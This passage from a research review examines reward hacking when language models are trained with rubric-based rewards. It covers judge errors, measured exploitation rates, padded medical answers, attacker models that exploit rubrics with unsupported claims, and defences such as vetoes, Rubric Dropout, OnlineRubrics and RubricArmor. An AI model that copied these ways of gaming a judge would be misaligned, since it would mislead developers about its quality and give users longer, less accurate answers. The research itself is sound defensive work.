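When developers notice an exploit, they can write a criterion against it. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, some policies wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and in a suitable style. Every checklist in the final experiments included this item, so the results do not show how much it helped. The item is also so broad that it brings back part of the overall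 judgment that checklists are meant to replace.

He et al. also added criteria against reward hacking when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Their full method, which included a specially trained rubric writer and judge, raised the score on their benchmark by 6.7 percentage points, so that gain can't be attributed to the added criteria alone.

If such a criterion is only one item in a sum, an exploit can still pay. In the burn example, a false claim costs 4 points, so it is worth making if it leads the judge to credit a criterion worth 5. *Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution* (2026), a different method from the CARE that weights judges' scores, prevents this with a veto:

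reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_m

Each s is the result of one of the m checks against exploits, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A single failure therefore reduces the reward to zero.

If the judge can veto a response, a false alarm wipes out the reward for a good one. Like a unanimous vote, a veto also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every response in a GRPO group fails.

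*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder veto for image models. If z is the reward from a model of human preferences, and v is 1 when a check detects an exploit and 0 otherwise, the adjusted reward is

z − v × max(z, 0)

A detected exploit reduces a positive reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. Passing the checks adds nothing to an image's reward, so the policy has no new score to optimize.

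With either veto, the judge can check only for exploits that someone has already described. Some methods, such as Yang and colleagues', therefore change the criteria during training.

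## How policies game a rubric

A policy can earn a high rubric score with a poor answer in two ways. It can lead the judge to mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it can meet most of the criteria with a bad answer because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment that measures the two problems separately.

### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

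The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

To choose these two judges, they had several candidates and a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the untrained policy's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mainly on the generous side. It gave credit when the majority did not on 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge is much more expensive to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

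During training, the panel served as the gold judge. It marked the policy's answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, and a criterion counted towards the panel's score only if all three models agreed that the answer met it. Because the answers, criteria and weights were identical, any gap between the two scores came from differences in how the panel and the training judge marked the answers.

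With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the judge's score and the panel's score rose together.

Results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but by their scores it lost about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

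*Judging the Judges* (2026) also reports that the choice of judge affects how much a model improves. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges on the same rubrics, and HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

### The exploitation rate

Comparing total scores does not show how much of what the policy is currently learning is real. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at new credit every 25 steps, using 300 test prompts in each domain. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. Then

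exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel models reject the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 30%, but it drops to zero if even one of them accepts it. The researchers therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

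| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of both runs with the weak judge, most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. That share can rise even if the number of undeserved credits stays the same, because the policy may be earning fewer deserved ones. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are undeserved early on and 39 of 60 are undeserved later, the share rises from 39% to 65%. The panel's score had stopped improving, so a lack of real progress probably explains part of the rise.

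Larger policies showed the same pattern. The team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each domain, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the individual panel members (79.4 to 81.3). GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel may therefore be wrong when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B, and some of the remaining 15–28% may not be exploitation. The experts also marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so their marks don't show how accurate the panel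 is on answers from a policy that has learned to score well with a judge.

Because running the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which compares the probability the policy assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without another judge.

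### How judges come to credit criteria wrongly

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented and all concern advice on treating a burn.

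- **Accepting part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires the answer to recommend cool running water and removing any rings near the burn. The answer mentions only the water, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
- **Crediting what the answer never states (34.6%).** The criterion requires advice to see a doctor about a burn on the face. The answer says only that facial burns can be serious, and the judge fills in the advice.
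- **Matching only the topic (29.4%).** The criterion requires a warning that ice can damage burned skin. The answer notes that many people reach for ice, and the judge accepts it because it discusses ice.

The judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, though the response did not need to include every listed example, so adding that instruction is not a solution. Writing each requirement as a separate criterion should reduce errors on compound criteria, but it would not stop a judge from inferring missing content or crediting a response that only matches the criterion's topic.

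GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges. These proportions also barely changed between domains or over training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking rubrics with language models, rather than weaknesses of a particular judge. If so, combining judges in an ensemble would probably leave many of the errors in place. However, a single model diagnosed all the cases, which may have made the two judges' errors look more alike than they were.

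In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had each earned credit for a criterion during training, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion while leaving the general remarks in place. In a control version, GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks and kept the required content.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting general remarks |
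|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The newer judge was more sensitive to the deletion, but it still credited most of the edited responses. Some edits may have left hints of the deleted content, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Still, the result suggests that a policy can often earn the same reward with general remarks as with the specific advice a criterion requires.

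### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the second problem in the medical run with the strong judge, where marking errors were less common. They had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. By majority vote, excluding ties, the panel favored the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

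In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also graded each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes results from repeating the test on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original, medical prompts | Trained, medical prompts | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
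| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The researchers first point to the imbalance in the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. The facts an answer should contain are much easier to list than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness and omissions slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The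 average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The panel graded answers by their number of errors, giving the lowest grade for five or more false claims, so a longer answer would receive a lower grade even if its error rate stayed the same.

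The researchers also instructed the panel to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The 78.4% figure partly depends on that instruction, though many patients would probably agree with it.

The overall grade fell less on HealthBench questions than on the medical prompts. One likely reason is that the answers became only 1.7 times as long, compared with nearly three times on the medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and omissions. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in grades, because the policy didn't train on them and the panel didn't use them for these grades.

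A stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 alone graded the answers, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. But a strong judge does not stop answers from getting longer. In *Judging the Judges*, 97% of the answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B hit a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% for the untrained model.

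Mahmoud and colleagues are cautious about what caused the decline, because their evidence is correlational. They did not change the balance of the rubrics and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much results would vary between training runs. Their reference was also a panel of models, which may share errors with the training judges.

### Missing criteria or the way marks add up

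*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with a different policy, a different training judge and three training runs for each method. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

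The researchers attribute much of the gaming to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important advice by meeting several easy criteria. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about 1.

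They then trained new policies on the same criteria but combined the marks differently. In one version, they sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In another, the judge gave a single grade for the whole rubric, as in the implicit method of Gunjal and colleagues.

| Medical policy | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
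| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Single grade for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so verbosity alone does not explain it. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third, and using a single grade recovered nearly 40%, which is good evidence that the summing rule contributes to the problem. But most of the loss remained under both alternatives, so the rubrics may also have been inadequate in other ways.

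The effect also depends on the subject. On comparable measures, training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting each group as a single description helped more.

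*Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares rewards for covering the rubric with a reward for precision, which usually means the share of included material that belongs there. On the 1-to-7 scales that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the precision reward produced answers that scored 2.64 points higher for conciseness and 0.76 higher for factual correctness, with completeness almost unchanged at 0.05 higher. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rewarding coverage encourages padding and that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce it.

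### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A rubric can also require the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that have no honest direct answer. Each task has a small set of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents can't support, for example because the evidence is missing or contradictory, or because the question rests on a false premise.

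One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no prevention trials and give no such probability. But a model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no probability scored 36.

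For every task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The test then has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, with no hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5, acting as the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest one.
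4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models. On 150 tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%, but the researchers had chosen these tasks because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had already failed on them. In a breakdown by task type for three Claude models, the attacker exploited 52% to 60% of the rubrics for questions with insufficient evidence and none for questions with a false premise.

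The researchers also tried a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the hard tasks, and exploited seven of the eleven models' rubrics even more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claims to make. The attacker exploited none of the 45 rubrics written directly from the certificates, but that result follows partly from the study's design, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as violations.

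Asking for better rubrics helped only partly. When the researchers told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence, exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defective rubrics before training.

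The exploitation figures depend heavily on which model checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only this model. Claude Opus 5 flagged 33.3% of the rubrics as exploited, Gemini-3.8-flash 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 75.6%. The other two models also flagged all 15 rubrics that Opus 5 did, but nobody has established which model is most accurate on the rest.

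These attacks also differ from ordinary training, because the attacker can read the rubric while a policy normally receives only rewards. In a small test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. At least one answer was honest for 13 of the tasks, and for all 13 the judge picked an honest one. But best-of-five applies very little optimization pressure (a KL divergence of about 0.8), so these rubrics might still fail in a long training run.

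## Varying, repairing and rewriting the rubric

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. If the policy learns that a tidy bulleted summary at the top is enough for the judge to mark an answer as well organized, that summary will earn the same credit at every later step, however poor the rest of the answer is. Model-written rubrics often repeat generic criteria such as good organization from prompt to prompt, so one shortcut can raise scores across much of the training data.

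### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the wording of the rubric alone and changes which criteria count. They borrowed the idea from neural networks, where switching off random units during training keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Each training step works like this for every prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the judge marks every criterion for each of them.
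2. The training code picks a random share f of the criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three.
3. Each response's reward is the weight of the kept criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of the kept criteria.
4. GRPO compares the rewards as usual, and the code draws a new subset at the next step.

All responses to a prompt share the same subset of criteria. Otherwise, one response might get mostly easy criteria and another mostly hard ones, and their rewards would not be comparable. The judge marks the whole list in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

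Dropout makes the reward less dependable for a response that relies on a single criterion. Let a_k be the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on criterion k. If each of K criteria drops out independently with probability f, the response's total lead has

mean = (1 − f) × (a₁ + … + a_K)

variance = f(1 − f) × (a₁² + … + a_K²)

With f = 0.5, a response that leads by 6 points on one criterion and a response that leads by 1 point on each of six both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.2 for the second. The first loses its whole lead on half the steps, and the second on one step in 64. Yang and colleagues suggest, as intuition only, that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement.

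The formulas describe the lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and that division weakens the argument. If the responses in a group differ only in whether they use the shortcut, the shortcut gets its full advantage on every step that keeps its criterion. On the other steps its advantage is zero, so the policy isn't pushed away from it. Dropping half the criteria would then roughly double the number of steps the policy needs to learn the shortcut, but the policy would still learn it.

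### Dropping near-duplicates together

One medical rubric in the training data is for a question about when children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Three of its 16 criteria cover the same fact, that the injury becomes much rarer after about age five. If dropout removes one of these criteria, the other two still reward the same content.

When r criteria repeat a requirement and each is dropped independently with probability f, all of them are dropped with probability f^r. For three copies and a 50% dropout rate, that is 12.5%. If the code instead drops exactly 8 of 16 criteria, the probability is 10%. Block Dropout drops the three copies together, so it removes the requirement 50% of the time.

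To find the copies, Yang and colleagues converted each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They linked criteria whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.62 and treated each group as a block, but split up very large groups. A slightly lower threshold often joined criteria that shared a topic without repeating a requirement. The grouping happens once, before training, and needs no judge.

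Repetition considerably weakens ordinary dropout. When the researchers replayed it on saved science responses, ignoring about half the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward within a group. They estimate that Block Dropout would remove about 30%.

### How much dropout helped

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with about 30 and 27 criteria per prompt, respectively. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gold judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the science policies on 368 questions from ResearchQA.

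Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline began.

| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
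| 1.7 billion | medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion | science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs scored above the matching run without dropout, and the other one tied. But the medical gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. The researchers ran almost every setting once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, and the other scored 23.1, which is about the same as the run without dropout. The table and the headline claim of a gain of up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard both use the higher score.

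The Block Dropout results have the same problem. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where the researchers compared the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

The 7-point science gain at 8 billion parameters is more convincing, but dropout did not prevent the gold score from falling. All three runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%, so dropout made the decline smaller but did not delay its start. With dropout, the training judge at step 600 still credited 34.7% of all criteria against the gold judge's verdict, compared with 43.4% without it.

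Rubric Dropout slows reward hacking and may also improve what the policy learns. Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the training prompts and compared policies trained with and without dropout at the same level of wrongly credited criteria. After the first pass, the dropout policy's gold score was 0.2 to 2.5 points higher in medicine and 1.6 points higher on average in science. If dropout only delayed the same decline, the scores should have matched. This comparison also rests on single runs.

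Stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. The 8-billion-parameter science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a gold judge can use a checkpoint from near the peak. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed, and it has little downside, since the policies still earned nearly the same score on the full training rubrics.

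A dropout rate of 30% to 50% seems reasonable. At 60%, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 0.5 points below the run without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, a method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the responses in a group. Its late gold score on the medical test was 27.0, lower than with an unchanged rubric, possibly because the criteria on which responses differ most include those the policy is just starting to game. The researchers tested a simplified version of POW3R in a single run, so this is weak evidence against the method. The result still suggests caution about choosing criteria by how well they separate responses, as several methods for rewriting rubrics do.

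### Writing criteria from the policy's own responses

Dropout can only vary the criteria a rubric already contains. If none of them penalizes padding, someone has to add one that does. The policy's responses during training can show which criteria are missing.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores the same as one that adds a useful remark about how specific the test is. Someone writing the rubric in advance probably wouldn't anticipate either remark, but the difference is easy to see with both answers side by side.

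Their method, OnlineRubrics, makes such comparisons at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to look for criteria that separate helpful responses from ones that game the system. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses against the combined list. The next step starts again from the human-written rubric.

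Rezaei and colleagues justify the additions with a bound on how far a training update can go wrong. If g is the update the true reward would give and ĝ is the update from the rubric, then

size of (g − ĝ) ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

where C depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The derivation assumes that every criterion in the rubric is part of true quality and that the judge marks each one correctly, so it gives no assurance about a new criterion that is itself mistaken.

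The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-controlled column corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
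| Human-written and a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written and new ones from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written and new ones from pairs with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written and new ones from pairs with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs of responses worked better than examining one response at a time, and better than the fixed list of requirements from the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues. But response length accounts for much of the improvement on AlpacaEval. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate. The new criteria then added 7.6 or 8.6 points to the ordinary rate, but only 3.5 or 2.4 to the length-controlled rate. The experiment shows that the new criteria led to better policies. It does not show whether hacking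 began later or did less damage, because Rezaei and colleagues did not track the gap between a training judge and a gold judge.

### Evolving rubrics for research reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. For the rubric, they first ran a search on each question and gave the results to GPT-4.1 to write the initial criteria, because a model writing a rubric from memory may not know the relevant facts. They used these criteria throughout training.

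At every step, GPT-4.1 then read all the responses in the group, including what each one had found in its searches, and proposed two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded strengths or newly discovered facts that the rubric did not yet cover. Negative criteria penalized bad habits that appeared in the group, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses.

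To stop the list from growing without limit, Shao and colleagues removed any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same. Of the rest, they kept only those whose scores had the highest standard deviations. This reduces the amount of judging needed, but it can also remove a criterion against copying once the policy has stopped copying. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Ranking by standard deviation also favors the same kind of criteria as POW3R does, though here new negative criteria may offset some of the risk.

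Training with the initial criteria alone lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. In separate 500-step runs with fixed rubrics, initial criteria based on search results led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search and 54.7 before the runs.

The benchmark average was still rising late in the long full training run, from 59.6 at step 1,000 to 65.6 at the end. This is encouraging compared with the medical and science policies without dropout, which peaked early, but the tasks, judges and starting models all differ. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results, and they did not measure how much of the reward was undeserved.

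### Training the model that writes the rubric

GPT-4.1 and o3-mini did not change during these experiments. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. The writer produces criteria for sets of responses from the current policy, so the rubric changes as those responses change. The writer's discriminability reward favors criteria that separate the responses, and its anchor reward uses a set of already ranked responses to check that the criteria separate them in the right direction.

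The second reward addresses a weakness of the first. A criterion that favors long answers might separate a group of answers very clearly while ranking the worst one highest. Comparing the criterion's verdicts with a known ranking can expose this, provided the ranked responses resemble what the policy now writes. In the appendix, the researchers derive a lower bound on how well the resulting rubric separates better from worse responses. They checked robustness and inspected rubrics by hand, but they say that none of this replaces large-scale human validation.

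*EvoRubrics* (2026) also trains a writer and a policy together, within each training step. It argues that rewriting rubrics only once per pass through the data is too slow for a policy that changes quickly. A rubric that is too strict at the start can fail nearly every response, which leaves GRPO little signal to learn from. A writer that adapts at each step can begin with easier criteria and add finer ones as the policy improves.

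*EvoRS* (2026) points out that these methods change the criteria but usually keep the rule that turns scores into a reward. If a new criterion penalizes an exploit, the policy can therefore keep using the exploit and make up the lost reward by meeting easier criteria.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Methods that learn from the policy's responses can respond to an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, look for loopholes in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written from the prompt alone and then repeats these steps:

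1. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task. It also describes the defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. If the answer misses any criterion, the attack has failed.
3. A quality checker, which sees neither the rubric nor the grades, decides whether the defect is really there and whether it does serious harm.
4. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that should catch the defect.
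5. The judge grades the same answer again. The method accepts the new rubric only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

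The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change, which happens for more than half the prompts. The rubrics hardly grow (from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on JudgeBench) because most repairs make existing criteria more precise.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the repaired rubrics ranked the better of two responses higher 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. The improvement varied with the model that wrote and repaired the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

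The researchers also generated rubrics for 2,000 user prompts and trained three small policies on them. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RubricArmor reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 31.9% with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 28.9% before training. Without the length correction, the *Chasing the Tail* policy was slightly ahead, so some of its advantage apparently came from writing longer responses.

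They call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, and the training runs were too short to provide much stronger evidence. Three passes through 2,000 prompts, with 128 prompts per update, come to about 47 updates. The gold scores in the Rubric Dropout experiments did not peak until after step 200, so a run of this length could easily end before any hacking becomes visible.

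### Whether a model can find the gaps in its own rubric

A model that overlooked a failure when it wrote a rubric may overlook it again when it revises the rubric. DynamicRubric warns that generated rubrics can inherit blind spots from the writer and the judge, and that repeated optimization can amplify them. RubricArmor is particularly exposed to this problem because it uses the same model as attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer. If that model does not recognize a false medical claim as false, it won't describe the claim as a defect when attacking or confirm the defect when checking.

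Qin and colleagues partly tested how persistent such failures are by having some models write several rubrics from scratch for each of their 45 hard tasks without an honest direct answer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six per task, and on 27 tasks the attacker exploited some of the six but not others. Many of its failures were therefore due to chance, and a second attempt could fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three per task, and the attacker exploited some but not all of them on only 7 tasks. Since the attacker exploited 81.5% of Sonnet's rubrics overall, it must have exploited all three on at least 32 of the 45 tasks. The attacker would succeed less often on ordinary tasks, but on these, asking the same model again often produced a rubric with the same gap.

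Updating a rubric is more likely to improve it if the rubric writer receives new information. In one variant of RubricArmor, the attacker described possible defects but didn't write an answer that contained them, which amounts to asking a model to criticize its own rubric. Accuracy reached 71.7%, barely above the 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and well below the full method's 77.1%. This would also explain why pairs of responses helped in OnlineRubrics and search results helped in DR Tulu.

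The added information may matter more than the strength of the writer. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model their policy had started from, and the policy still gained 4.4 points over 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But these gains in benchmark scores don't show that Qwen3-8B would detect an exploit that its own judgments already reward.

What the writer can find also depends on which responses it sees. If every response in a group has picked up the same habit, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, and comparing them with the previous step's policy will reveal little if the habit spread slowly. Comparing them with the starting model's responses should make the change much easier to see. Wang and colleagues' agent similarly found exploits in training logs with the help of comparisons between early and late responses. In the OnlineRubrics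 experiments, comparing against the starting model worked about as well as comparing against the previous policy, but those experiments measured benchmark scores, not how many exploits each comparison caught.

Some of the information should come from outside the models involved. A developer could have people review a sample of accepted changes, give the writer source documents, or use a model from another family to confirm defects. None of these guarantees that the rubric will cover the next exploit, and using another model family helps less because models from different families share some errors.

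Rewriting the rubric also does little to reduce the judge's own marking errors, the other weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. Fan and Yoon therefore address both weaknesses in MetaRubric, which adapts the rubric to the policy's responses and takes into account whether a response contains the evidence for the credit it receives.

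## Retraining the judge as the policy changes

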